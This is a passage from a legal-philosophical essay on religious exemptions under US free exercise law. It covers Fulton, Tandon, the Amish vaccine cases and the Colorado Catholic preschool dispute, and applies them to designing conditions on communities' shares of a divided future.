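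Philadelphia contracts with private agencies that screen people who want to become foster parents. One agency, Catholic Social Services, would not assess same-sex married couples because it believed marriage is between a man and a woman, and the city stopped referring children to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Fulton v. Philadelphia* (2021) describes the contract clause that decided the resulting lawsuit. The clause barred agencies from rejecting a family because of sexual orientation unless the city's commissioner of human services granted an exception, in the commissioner's "sole discretion".

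No commissioner had ever granted an exception. The city also argued that the exception clause did not cover the screening of foster parents. An appeals court had found no religious hostility and upheld the city's policy under *Smith*.

In June 2021 all nine justices ruled for the agency. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that a power to waive a rule lets the government decide which reasons for breaking it "are worthy of solicitude". Because the contract gave the city that power, the ban was not generally applicable, even though the city had not used the power. The city therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny.

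The city said it wanted as many foster parents as possible, protection from lawsuits, and equal treatment for couples and children. Roberts accepted that these aims might justify a ban in general, but he asked whether they justified refusing this one agency an exception. The city had little evidence that excusing the agency would reduce the supply of foster parents or lead to lawsuits. Blackmun had applied the test this way in the peyote case, while O'Connor had looked at the rule as a whole. Her approach would have given the city a much better chance.

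Lupu and Tuttle, in *The Radical Uncertainty of Free Exercise Principles*, call the ruling's central argument "spectacularly specious". They point out that officials at unemployment offices like the one in *Sherbert* hear excuses every day, while Philadelphia had held every agency, religious or secular, to the same ban. They also object that a court can't infer how much the city cares about discrimination from a power to grant exceptions that the city never used.

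I think they are right that a city can keep a waiver in reserve for emergencies without admitting that its aim is unimportant. They are less convincing about the clean record, which doesn't show that the commissioner would treat religious and secular reasons alike, because perhaps nobody with an appealing secular reason had ever asked. A small creed would learn how the commissioner ranked its reasons only after being refused.

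Before *Fulton*, many lower courts looked at why a waiver existed and how officials had used it. Now the waiver's existence can be enough to support a religious objector's claim. The Volokh Conspiracy summarized the holding as requiring a government whose rule allows "entirely discretionary exceptions" to generally grant them to religious objectors too.

Philadelphia could respond by deleting the clause, as Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in his separate opinion. The agency would then be no better off, and nobody else could get a waiver either. The designers of conditions on shares of the future would face the same difficulty if they adopted Roberts's reasoning. Rules meant to last thousands of years need a provision for unforeseen circumstances, and "unless the council permits otherwise" is the obvious wording. A safer clause would list the grounds for a waiver and let officials decide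 only whether the facts fit them.

### The Newark beards

Listing the grounds for exceptions in advance doesn't help if the list favours secular reasons. As an appeals court judge, Alito (1999) considered such a list in *Fraternal Order of Police Newark Lodge No. 12 v. City of Newark*. The Newark police had required male officers to shave their beards since 1971, but excused officers with medical reasons, typically a skin condition, and officers working undercover.

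Faruq Abdul-Aziz and Shakoor Mustafa, both Sunni Muslims, believed that their religion required them to grow beards. An imam said that for a man who could grow a beard, going without one was as serious a sin as eating pork. The department did not dispute the officers' sincerity, but it began disciplinary proceedings that could have led to their dismissal.

The department argued that federal disability law required it to make medical exceptions. Alito answered that federal civil rights law imposed a parallel duty to accommodate religion. The department also said that its medical exception covered a fixed category, so no official was weighing individual excuses. Alito thought this made things worse, because an official weighing excuses might rank secular motives above religious ones, while a fixed medical exception applied that ranking to everyone.

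Judge Alito accepted exceptions that did not undermine a rule's purpose. Undercover officers could wear beards without affecting the force's uniform appearance, because the public is not supposed to recognize them as police. Similarly, he reasoned that the prescription exception in Oregon's drug law fit the state's aim of curbing the unregulated use of dangerous drugs, because a doctor's prescription is a form of regulation. But a uniformed officer's beard affects uniformity equally whether he wears it for medical or religious reasons. By allowing only the medical beard, Newark had made a "value judgment" that health could outweigh uniformity but religion could not.

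Alito still connected the exception to motive, calling it "sufficiently suggestive of discriminatory intent". But he cited no insult to Islam, and Newark could have adopted the same policy out of thoughtlessness. The Supreme Court later stopped connecting such exceptions to motive.

### One hair salon is enough

During the COVID-19 pandemic, California limited both religious and secular gatherings in private homes to three households. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (April 2021), the Supreme Court blocked the limit for people who wanted to hold larger religious gatherings at home. The Court ruled five to four, in a short unsigned order on an emergency application.

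Under the order, a law faces strict scrutiny if it treats "any comparable secular activity" better than religious exercise, even if it treats other secular activities just as badly as religious exercise. To decide whether two activities are comparable, judges must consider the risk each poses to the interest the government asserts, not people's reasons for gathering. California let hair salons, shops, cinemas and indoor restaurants bring together more than three households, so it had to show that worship at home was more dangerous than these activities even when worshippers took the same precautions.

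Emory Law (2021) points out that the majority's rule depends heavily on the word "any", which the majority itself emphasized. All the justices agreed that a state must treat religious conduct as well as it treats comparable secular conduct. But suppose a city closes 99 kinds of gathering place, including churches, and leaves one open. If the open one is as risky as a church, the churches have a claim under the majority's rule, even though almost every other kind of gathering place is closed too.

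Justice Elena Kagan's dissent compared prayer meetings at home with secular meetings at home, which California restricted equally. She said the law does not require a state to treat "apples and watermelons" alike. She also cited uncontested testimony from the state's health experts that people talk for longer at social gatherings than in shops, that houses are smaller and less well ventilated, and that guests are less likely to wear masks or keep their distance.

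The majority's principle was sounder than its application. Kagan had the better argument about the evidence. If risk decides whether activities are comparable, uncontested testimony about risk should carry great weight, and the majority hardly engaged with it. But her choice of comparison is easier to abuse than the majority's. A government that could insist on comparing only gatherings in the same kind of building could escape review by drawing its categories narrowly enough.

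### Choosing the description of the interest

Comparability depends on the government's interest, so a lawyer can change the result by describing that interest differently. For example, a law might require vaccination for school and excuse children whom a vaccine would harm, but not children whose parents object on religious grounds.

Described narrowly, the aim is to prevent the transmission of measles in schools. An unvaccinated child can catch measles and pass it on whatever the reason for missing the vaccine, so the medical exception threatens that aim as much, child for child, as a religious exemption would. On that description the two are comparable, and strict scrutiny applies because the law treats the secular one better.

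If the aim is described more broadly, as protecting children's health, the medical exemption partly serves it by sparing children who would react badly to the vaccine. A religious exemption leaves a child unprotected with no medical benefit in return. The two exemptions are then no longer comparable, and the law needs to pass only rational basis review, even though neither the law nor anyone's conduct has changed.

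Describing the government's aim more broadly can hurt its case. If Hialeah aimed to spare animals pain, hunters were comparable to Santeria priests, but they were not if it aimed only to spare animals pain inside city homes. Governments can also write an exception into the aim. Newark might have said that it wanted its officers to look as uniform as their health allowed, and medical beards would then have fit that aim by definition.

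Reviewers can guard against this by preferring a description that the rule-makers wrote before anyone challenged the rule, and by checking whether the rule-makers pursue the same aim elsewhere. Neither check always works. When New York's legislators ended religious exemptions from school vaccination in 2019, their papers mentioned both protecting everyone's health and keeping vaccination rates high enough to prevent outbreaks, so a lawyer for either side could quote them.

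### What an exception reveals

The main criticism of this approach is that nearly every law has exceptions. Oregon's drug law and the Morrill Act's bigamy section both had them. If any exception made a law fail, *Smith* would protect almost no law, and judges would again have to weigh religious objections one at a time. Lupu and Tuttle warn that narrowing what counts as generally applicable threatens to undermine the framework on which *Smith* rests.

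Alito's Newark opinion contains the best reply. An exception counts only if it undermines the law's aim, which is why the exceptions for prescription drugs and undercover officers' beards did not matter. An exception that does undermine the aim shows how much the lawmaker values that aim. If a police department already gives up some uniformity by allowing beards for officers with a skin condition, it can't easily claim that uniformity is too important to make the same concession to an officer who fears damnation for shaving.

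The reply works well for beards but less well when each exception adds to the harm. A school of 1,000 pupils that needs 95 percent of them vaccinated to prevent outbreaks can safely admit 50 who are not. If 10 pupils have medical exemptions, the school has room for 40 more, so it could not excuse all of them if 60 families objected on religious grounds. The medical exception shows only that the school will tolerate 10 unvaccinated pupils, and is little evidence of whether it would tolerate 70.

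Even here the exception has some value as evidence, because it shows that 40 places remain. A school under strict scrutiny might have to explain why it offered none of them to believers. For conduct conditions on shares, this suggests asking how much total damage the rule-makers can accept and who has permission to cause it, though that question goes beyond what courts have decided.

### The Amish schools

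The largest test of these ideas since 2025 has been over vaccination. In June 2019, New York, the centre of the worst American measles outbreak in over 25 years, repealed its religious exemption but kept the medical one. The state later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The schools and several Amish representatives sued, but a federal district judge dismissed their case before trial, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2025.

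According to SCOTUSblog, the petitioners in *Miller v. McDonald* asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a law may refuse religious exemptions while allowing secular ones, and whether to reconsider *Smith*. On 8 December 2025 the Court set aside the appeals court's judgment without deciding either question, and told that court to review the case again in light of *Mahmoud*, the storybook case. *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal* notes that the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions, and calls the signal hard to ignore.

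The Second Circuit reached the same result anyway in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), issued on 30 June. It adopted the broad description of New York's interest, which is protecting the health of all its residents. It reasoned that the medical exception avoids harm to children who cannot safely take a vaccine, while religious exemptions only add to the risk of disease. It also relied on how common religious exemptions had been before the repeal. They had outnumbered medical ones by five to one, and in six schools near the centre of the outbreak, up to 20 percent of pupils had them.

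The Amish replied that their small, isolated communities posed much less risk than all the medically exempt children in the state combined. The judges refused to compare the groups that way. They said that almost every pupil in an Amish school was unvaccinated, and that legislators had worried most about such clusters. Measles and other diseases had also spread in Amish communities despite their isolation.

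The point about clusters is stronger than the point about health because it is based on risk, as *Tandon* requires, and does not depend on a convenient description of the aim. It would have been stronger still after a trial. The Amish alleged that 66,000 other pupils were unvaccinated and had no exemption, but the court dismissed this as speculative. Judges should be reluctant to apply a legal test that depends on comparing risks before either side has had to prove its figures.

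The court distinguished New York's system from Philadelphia's by the discretion each gives officials. In New York, a doctor must certify every year that a particular vaccine is unsafe for a particular child under recognized medical standards. School officials can ask for more information but cannot decide which reasons deserve sympathy. The Amish alleged that half the pupils at one school had medical exemptions while another school in the same community had none. The judges answered that nobody could infer favouritism from this without knowing the pupils' medical needs. That is true, but the parents could hardly have obtained other children's medical records.

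The court then turned to *Mahmoud*, under which courts apply strict scrutiny to some burdens on parents even if the law is neutral and generally applicable. The burden must have the same character as the one in *Yoder*, the earlier Amish schooling case, meaning that it substantially interferes with a child's religious development. The judges held that a vaccine requirement is a different kind of burden, however heavy, because it does not teach children anything against their parents' faith. This distinction follows the Supreme Court's wording, but it can give parents a stronger claim against a storybook than against an injection they consider sinful.

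Other courts have mostly taken the same side. In April 2026 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, lifted an order imposing a religious exemption on West Virginia's school vaccine law. Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented, reading the Supreme Court's action in *Miller* as an instruction to apply *Mahmoud* to vaccine mandates. The California Attorney General's *Citation of Supplemental Authority* (2026) pointed a third appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to the New York ruling. The Ninth Circuit had heard a vaccine case that spring.

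Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026) reported in October that the Amish had gone back to the Supreme Court. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that on 3 December the justices turned down a related request from James Childs, a father in Maine who had argued that the state could not refuse his son a religious exemption while excusing other children on medical grounds. Only Alito and Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that they would have granted it. Because Childs had filed an emergency appeal, the refusal does not settle whether medical and religious exemptions are comparable. The Court may say more about exceptions in *St. Mary*, the preschool case it heard in November. Stanton's *Brett Kavanaugh asks Trump DOJ lawyer if religious exemptions offer "favor* (2026) reports that the challengers in that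 case argue that Colorado has granted numerous exceptions to its equal-enrolment rule.

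## Conditions on receiving a public benefit

The Catholic preschools in *St. Mary* may admit whichever families they like without being fined, but Colorado will not pay for their pupils unless they change their admissions policy. A condition on a benefit withholds the benefit from people who will not give up certain conduct, instead of punishing them for it as a ban would. Conduct conditions on shares of the future work the same way, so their designers need to know whether such a condition is gentler than a ban.

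One answer is yes, because a government owes nobody the benefit. If Colorado had never started a preschool programme, Catholic parents would have paid for preschool themselves, and they still can. In the Tenth Circuit's ruling in *St. Mary Catholic Parish in Littleton v. Roy* (2025), Judge Federico quoted a 1973 Supreme Court remark that a duty to tolerate some private discrimination is not a duty to support it.

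The other answer is that losing a benefit open to everyone else is a penalty. Stanton reports that the programme is worth more than $6,000 to a family. A family that loses $6,000 because of its school's beliefs falls as far behind its neighbours as it would if nobody received the benefit and it alone were fined $6,000.

These answers measure the loss from different starting points, and each has awkward results. If we compare people only with their own position before the programme, a state could offer free preschool to everyone except Jews. If we compare them only with what others now receive, a pacifist who refuses to enlist could call the loss of a soldier's pay a fine on pacifism. But the army pays soldiers for the work he refuses to do, so it also matters how closely a condition relates to the benefit's purpose.

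The first comparison may not even favour Colorado, because a state that subsidises other preschools can leave an excluded one worse off than if it subsidised none. The excluded preschool still charges full fees, so it will probably lose pupils to its rivals. The Catholic preschools say their enrolment has dropped 20 percent since the programme began, according to the Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026). In *Amicus Brief*, written in support of the schools, Shapiro, Garnett and Burrus (2025) say the exclusion forced at least one to close. Other causes could explain some of this.

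### What earlier conditions turned on

Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist, lost her job at a South Carolina textile mill because she would not work on Saturdays. She could not find other work that left Saturdays free, and the state denied her unemployment benefits. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for her. Justice William Brennan reasoned that making her choose between her Sabbath and her benefits burdened her religion in the same way as a fine for Saturday worship. He also noted that South Carolina protected people who refused to work on Sundays.

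Justice John Harlan argued in dissent that the state had treated Sherbert like anyone else who was unavailable for personal reasons, such as a mother with nobody to look after her children. He disagreed with the majority partly about the purpose of the fund, which he thought was meant for people who could not find work rather than those who could not accept the work available.

In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the benefit was exemption from federal taxes and the condition was that a school not discriminate by race. The university believed that the Bible forbids interracial marriage, and its rules made interracial dating grounds for expulsion. The tax authorities withdrew its exemption, and the Court upheld their decision. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that this burdened the university's religion but found that the government had a compelling interest in ending racial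 discrimination in education. He added that losing a tax benefit would not stop a school from observing its religious tenets. The university did keep its dating rule, until 2000.

The scholarship condition in *Locke v. Davey* (2004) depended on what a student planned to study. Washington State let scholarship holders attend religious colleges but not take degrees in devotional theology. Joshua Davey wanted to become a pastor, so he gave up his scholarship. The Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the state had merely chosen not to fund one kind of instruction, and that Americans had objected since the founding to paying taxes to support clergy.

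Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that when a state makes a benefit generally available, the benefit becomes part of "the baseline against which burdens on religion are measured". This was consistent with *Smith*, which he wrote, because Washington had singled out theology by name. But it shows that he thought withholding a benefit could violate the Free Exercise Clause.

In *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010), Hastings College of the Law, a public school in San Francisco, gave student groups funds, publicity and the use of its name on the condition that they let any student become a member or officer. The Christian Legal Society required members to sign a statement of faith and excluded people for what it called unrepentant homosexual conduct. Hastings won by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the school was "dangling the carrot of subsidy, not wielding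 the stick of prohibition", and pointed out that the group could still meet and reach students in other ways. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the school had produced the all-comers rule as a pretext after the group sued.

The subsidy in *Martinez*, which Ginsburg called a carrot, was small, and the group could do without it. The case is therefore a fair precedent for conditions on minor subsidies, but it offers little guidance on conditions attached to something a community needs to survive.

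### What a recipient is and what it would do

Starting in 2017, the Supreme Court decided three funding cases in favour of religious claimants. Missouri had refused a church's preschool a grant to resurface its playground with recycled tyres. Montana had kept scholarship money from any church-controlled school. Chief Justice John Roberts found that Montana excluded schools "solely because of religious status" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Public funding for religious preschools to face First Amendment test*). In the Missouri case, Roberts had written that Davey, by contrast, lost a scholarship because of what he proposed to do with it.

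Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that anyone could apply this distinction between status and use. In a separate opinion in the Missouri case, he asked whether a religious man says grace before dinner or a man begins his meal in a religious way.

In *Carson v. Makin* (2022), Maine defended a program that paid private-school tuition for children in districts that provided no secondary school, but only if the school was "nonsectarian". Its lawyers relied on the distinction, arguing that Maine did not object to a school's being religious, only to its using public money to teach religion.

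Roberts, writing for six justices, gave the distinction little weight for two reasons. Passing on a faith to children is central to what a religious school is, so a school barred from doing so is in effect excluded because of its identity. Enforcing the distinction would also require officials to examine how each school taught its faith, which would involve the government in religious questions. He limited *Locke* to the training of clergy.

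His first reason resembles the main objection to *Reynolds*. Maine would have paid for a church school that taught no religion, much as Congress had left George Reynolds free to believe in polygamy but not to practice it. The reason is a good one, but *Carson* does not settle every dispute about how recipients use a benefit. Maine objected to the teaching because it was religious. A funder that applies one rule to religious and secular recipients alike can deny having that objection, as Colorado does.

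### Colorado's programme

Colorado voters approved funding for universal preschool in 2020. Dunn (2026), in *More First Amendment Folly in Colorado*, says the programme pays for up to 15 hours a week per child at public and private preschools. Parents rank up to five preschools on a website, and an algorithm matches each child with one. About 2,000 preschools take part, and the Tenth Circuit counted 40 religious preschools among them.

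To receive the money, a preschool must agree to give children an equal opportunity to enrol regardless of race, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity, income, housing situation or disability. The rule covers the family's characteristics as well as the child's.

The Archdiocese of Denver told its parish preschools not to sign. Parents at these schools must affirm that they will live by Catholic teaching, and the archdiocese believes that enrolling the child of a same-sex couple is likely to cause "intractable conflicts". The two parishes that sued, St. Mary and St. Bernadette, do not automatically refuse such children, but they want to consider the parents' relationship and the child's gender identity.

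The archdiocese did let several preschools run by its charitable arm, Catholic Charities, join the programme on the state's terms. It considers them a separate ministry with a different theological purpose. Their participation could suggest that the condition excludes no creed, even though it may exclude the parishes' creed.

The parishes, the archdiocese and two Catholic parents sued in 2023. They lost most of their case at trial and lost the appeal in September 2025. Another federal judge in Colorado had ruled for a different Christian preschool in February 2025, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer.

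### The alleged exceptions

The schools argued that the equal-opportunity rule was not generally applicable because Colorado had made exceptions to it. They pointed to four provisions.

- Preschools could give preference to members of their own religious congregation.
- Under a catch-all clause, they could ask the state to approve a preference for families from a "specific community" or with particular interests.
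- Preschools working towards the state's quality standards could get a temporary waiver.
- Preschools could reserve places for children with disabilities, and those in Head Start, a federal programme for poor families, could follow its eligibility rules.

Colorado had added the congregation preference after talks with religious preschools, including St. Mary's. The trial judge held that the state could not allow that preference and still require the Catholic schools to ignore families' religious affiliation. The schools won on this issue, but the state then deleted the preference, so religious preschools across Colorado lost a concession.

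The dispute over the catch-all clause was partly about facts. The state had approved 17 requests, including preferences for teenage parents, vaccinated children and residents of one housing development. At trial, a lawyer asked the programme's director whether a preschool might prefer "gender-nonconforming children" or children of colour from underserved areas. She said it might, as long as it did not discriminate in ways the rule forbids. In their question to the justices, printed in the Supreme Court's *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026), the schools describe Colorado as already allowing preschools to admit only such children. That overstates the record, because the Tenth Circuit found that the state had never considered these hypothetical cases, and the regulations make every preference subject to the equal-opportunity rule.

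The court also found that the temporary waiver could not apply to discrimination. A preschool may need time to train its staff, but one that turns children away can comply simply by changing its policy.

The places reserved for poor and disabled children were harder for the state to explain, because the rule requires equal opportunity "regardless of" income and disability. Judge Federico read those words as protecting only children who are poor or disabled, since the legislature wanted more of them in preschool. He added that even if the preferences were exceptions, they did not undermine the state's effort to remove barriers caused by stigma against gay and transgender people. His reading makes sense of the programme, but the preferences look more like exceptions if the state's interest is described more broadly, as the schools described it, as equal access for all children.

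### The appeals court's answer to Carson

The schools also argued that they should win under *Carson* even if the rule had no exceptions. They said Colorado had excluded them because of their religious exercise, and that this was enough to require strict scrutiny. Bomboy quotes their complaint that the state welcomes religious preschools "provided they abandon disfavored religious practices".

The Tenth Circuit answered that *Carson* and the two cases before it concerned states that excluded people explicitly because they were religious. Colorado had invited religious preschools to join and let them teach their faith with public money. Colorado's condition on admissions applied to every preschool, so the court applied *Smith*, found no hostility to Catholicism, and upheld the rule under rational basis review.

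Judge Federico gave a practical reason for reading *Carson* narrowly. American law sometimes treats a sincere ethical conviction as equivalent to a religious one. If any condition that burdened a sincere practice triggered strict scrutiny, he wrote, a state could attach almost no conditions to school funding. Under such a rule, designers of a divided future would have the same problem on a larger scale, because utilitarians and paperclip-makers would have as good a claim to an exemption as Catholics.

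His opinion treats the loss of a benefit in two ways. Discussing *Carson*, he accepted that refusing a benefit because of religious identity is a penalty. Later he rejected the schools' claim that the rule violated their freedom of association, partly because Colorado "merely conditions funds" and fines nobody. These passages are consistent if the reason for the refusal decides whether it is a penalty. But then whether a rule is a ban or a condition matters less than whether it is targeted or general.

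### Before the Supreme Court

On 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide two questions. The first is whether proving that a law is not generally applicable requires showing either unlimited official discretion or exceptions for identical secular conduct. The second is whether *Carson* displaces *Smith* only when a government explicitly excludes religious people and institutions. The schools had also asked the Court to overrule *Smith*, but the Court did not take up that question, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Grants Review on When Religious Schools Can Be Excluded* (2026).

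At the argument on 3 November, Nicholas Reaves represented the schools, and Sarah Harris of the federal Justice Department argued in their support. Reaves said that admitting Catholic preschools would add places without taking any away. Helen Norton, for Colorado, said the state asked them to meet only the conditions it set for every preschool it funded.

Several conservative justices doubted that the rule solved a real problem. Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw an obvious "win/win", because only 34 of Colorado's preschools were Catholic and same-sex couples could choose from the rest. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the Catholic preschools had ever turned such a couple away. Norton could cite only a fifth-grader at St. Bernadette's school, and Barrett replied, according to Dunn, that a fifth-grader is not in preschool. Norton said the state wanted "equal opportunity, not some opportunity".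 She answered Kavanaugh that preschools are not interchangeable, because a family may need one that opens early or one where a sibling is already enrolled.

Norton's point about choice is sound, but it also supports the other side. If the nearest preschool is not a good substitute for the one a same-sex couple wants, a secular preschool is not a good substitute for the one a Catholic couple wants. The couples differ in that the same-sex couple wants a school to admit its child, while the Catholic couple wants a school that may refuse someone else's child.

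Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson asked what would follow for race, and Balls and Strikes' *Supreme Court Leaning Yes on Publicly Financed Discrimination Against 4-Year-Olds* (2026) quotes her as seeing "no principled basis" for distinguishing a school that refuses gay couples' children from one that refuses Black children. One possible answer, based on *Bob Jones*, is that the government could meet strict scrutiny in a race case and fail it here. But the Court would then have to say that one kind of discrimination matters less than the other, which is a moral judgment rather than a neutral reading of the rule.

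The justices also disagreed about what equal treatment requires. The Advocate's *Supreme Court justices split over taxpayer funding for Catholic schools* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan asked, "Do you have to treat them better?" Kavanaugh asked Harris whether giving a Jewish service member Saturdays off is a favour or a way of ensuring equal opportunity. Harris said it protects a constitutional right. Kavanaugh's example resembles *Sherbert*, but accommodating Sherbert's Sabbath cost the state only money, while a family turned away by a Catholic preschool loses the place it wanted.

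Roberts told Norton that the effect of Colorado's law was "pretty much the same" as that of Maine's. That is true for St. Mary's, because both laws deny a religious school funding. But Maine's condition excluded every school that taught religion, while 40 religious preschools have satisfied Colorado's. If the effect on a single school were enough to decide the case, *Smith* could hardly remain good law in funding cases, since Oregon's peyote ban had a severe effect on the Native American Church.

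The justices had not ruled by early December 2026, and the last entry in the Supreme Court's docket for *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2025) is the argument. The court's reasoning will matter as much as which side wins. If the schools win because the rule has exceptions, Colorado could try to save it by deleting some preferences, as it has done once already. If they win under *Carson*, redrafting would not help, because the state would need a compelling reason to apply even a rule without exceptions to the schools.

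### When a condition is coercive

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens to the slave, but a threat when compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Congress's terms for Utah's statehood were ambiguous in the same way, because the alternative to accepting them was more years of a punishment Congress had chosen.

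The size of the stake affects how free people are to refuse a condition. The Supreme Court has considered this in cases about federal grants to states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5 percent of a state's highway money unless the state raised its drinking age. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money, more than a tenth of an average state's budget, to make the state expand the programme. Chief Justice Roberts called that threat "a gun to the head". A community's share of the future might be everything it will ever have, so by this measure a threat to withhold it would be far more coercive.

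People can also refuse a condition more easily if they have an alternative. The Christian Legal Society could meet without the law school's backing, and Bob Jones University could pay taxes. Catholic parents can pay school fees if they can afford them. If a division covered every reachable galaxy, a community that rejected its terms would have no unclaimed place to settle, so the condition would work as a ban.

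Ownership matters because people may usually attach terms to their own gifts. A donor who funds preschools can insist that they all teach chess. A state has less freedom because it spends taxes that Catholics also pay. The designers of a division would have even less, because they would have neither made nor bought the galaxies. If a community already has a fair claim to part of the future, a condition on that part threatens to take away something it is entitled to. The argument that whoever may withhold a thing may also attach terms to it helps the designers only if they were entitled to withhold it.

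A coercive condition can still be justified. A rule against torturing people inside a share would be justified even if the community had nowhere else to go, because an outright ban on torture would be justified too. A division could limit the conditions on the basic share each community needs to those that would be justified as outright bans, and attach more demanding terms only to extra resources that the community could refuse and still live by its creed. No court has ruled on such an arrangement, but it would reserve the more lenient treatment of conditions for cases like *Martinez*, where people can do without the benefit.

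## Unequal burdens without hostile intent

A condition may deprive one community of its central rite while most others lose only a convenience, even if its drafters have nothing against any creed, write no exceptions into it, and want to prevent a real harm. Under *Smith*, an American church in that position usually has no constitutional claim. Many judges and scholars think it should have one, and they disagree with *Smith*'s defenders mainly about what equal treatment means when one rule affects people so differently.

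### Two kinds of neutrality

The terms formal and substantive neutrality that Souter used in the Hialeah case came from a 1990 article by the law professor Douglas Laycock, who defined them a little differently. For Laycock, a government observes formal neutrality if it never classifies people or conduct by religion, whether to help or to burden them. It observes substantive neutrality if it does as little as possible to encourage or discourage religious belief and practice.

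These ideas can require opposite things. Congress's exception for communion wine violated formal neutrality because it classified drinkers by religion, but it left Catholics roughly where they had been before Prohibition. *Smith* follows neither idea completely. It lets legislatures grant religious exemptions, which formal neutrality forbids, but doesn't require them to, as substantive neutrality often would.

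An exemption can also encourage religion. If a government excuses one church's members from conscription, people have a reason to join that church in wartime. Laycock (2009), in *The Religious Exemption Debate*, replies that most exemptions don't lead people to take up a practice they weren't already drawn to. This is more plausible for peyote than for a tax break. McConnell (1990), in *Free Exercise Revisionism and the Smith Decision*, addresses tax breaks with a separate rule that an exemption need not leave believers better off than they would be if the government programme did not exist. He would therefore refuse them a tax deduction for the cost of worship, because without an income tax they would pay the whole cost themselves.

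The philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction between neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A state is neutral in aim if it does nothing intended to favour one view of the good life over another. It is neutral in effect if none of its policies makes any view more likely to win adherents, or if it compensates for those that do. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible, because any constitution influences which ways of life survive. For example, a right to leave one's community will shrink creeds that depend on isolation.

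Rawls's argument defeats a demand for equal results. It is a much weaker objection to substantive neutrality as Laycock defines it, which only requires a government to avoid unnecessary pressure. A division of the future could not guarantee that every creed would flourish, but its designers could ask whether a particular condition had to burden one creed so heavily.

Law and Religion Forum's *The Disintegration of Neutrality* (2012) adds neutrality of justification to the list and says that having so many versions of neutrality makes it hard for people to know what the law is and obey it. Drafters of conditions could avoid some of that trouble by stating which version they mean.

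### Laws written around the majority

Laycock's argument for exemptions starts with the Quakers, whom Massachusetts once banned. If the colony had let them in but made them attend the official church, he says, a conscientious Quaker still could not have lived there. Now suppose it had dropped every religious requirement but made all residents serve in the army and swear an oath before testifying in court. Quakers could do neither, and neighbours could cheat them, knowing they could never testify. Laycock concludes that banning practices central to a faith is equivalent to banning its adherents.

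McConnell explains why such laws get passed without ill will. In *Stansbury v. Marks* (1793), a Pennsylvania court sitting on a Saturday fined a Jewish witness, Jonas Phillips, £10 for refusing to be sworn on his Sabbath. Nobody had chosen Saturday sittings to hurt Jews, but the courts closed on Sundays, when most Pennsylvanians were in church, so Christians never faced the same choice. McConnell thinks the least burdensome and most neutral solution was to excuse Saturday observers from testifying that day.

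McConnell argues that every law that prompts a religious claim, not just one that sets a day of rest, looks like a religious choice to the people it burdens. He cites the different treatment of wine and peyote as one example. He calls legislators "selectively sensitive" because they notice when a law would injure a large faith but may never learn that it injures a small one. He sees the courts as a place where small religions can get the hearing that large ones already get in politics.

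He also compares religion with disability. An architect who leaves out a wheelchair ramp usually does not mean to exclude anyone, but the building still excludes people because they differ from those the architect had in mind. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out the burden an accommodation can place on others. Some religious exemptions, unlike a cheap ramp, injure people who never agreed to bear the risk.

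McConnell's answer to that problem is that the government generally should not stop a practice that affects only members of the religious community, with a narrow exception for injury to children. He accepts this rule even when the result is uncomfortable. For example, he thinks the Supreme Court was wrong to let the government withdraw Bob Jones University's tax exemption over its ban on interracial dating, because only people who joined the university had to obey the ban.

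Applied to shares of the future, McConnell's rule would protect almost anything a distant community did, since nearly all of it would be internal to the community. The rule is safe only if membership is voluntary. A student can leave Bob Jones University, but a person born on a remote share might have no way out and no knowledge of anywhere else. Drafters who wanted to use the rule would first have to guarantee a right to leave that people could exercise in practice.

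### Why only religion?

William Marshall, a law professor and a leading academic critic of religious exemptions, argued in 1990 that they are unworkable because judges would have to decide what counts as a religion and who is sincere. He also argued that they are discriminatory because they protect a person who breaks a law for religious reasons but not one who breaks it for an equally serious secular conviction.

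Laycock accepts part of this and would also protect secular conscience when people hold it with religious intensity. During the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court let nonreligious objectors to all war qualify for the same exemption as Quakers. Laycock doesn't expect many such claims, because nonbelievers mostly get their morality from the same modern culture that produces the laws. He finds only one prominent example, military service, where courts have had to decide serious claims of this kind.

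His forecast is reasonable for the United States but would be a poor guide to a divided future. Secular creeds such as the paperclip sect might want their own shares because their values differed from the majority's. Protecting all deep convictions equally would answer Marshall's complaint about discrimination, but it would raise Judge Federico's worry in the preschool case that few conditions would survive.

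### All or nobody

The political theorist Brian Barry argued against exemptions in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He held that a law should bind everybody if the case for it is good enough, and that a good enough case for an exemption probably means there should be no such law. One of his examples was the crash helmet law, since Sikhs cannot wear a helmet over a turban. In Barry's view, the law leaves a Sikh with the same opportunity to ride a motorcycle as anyone else, and his belief keeps him from using it. Barry allowed that a government might grant exemptions out of generosity or prudence, but he denied that justice normally required them.

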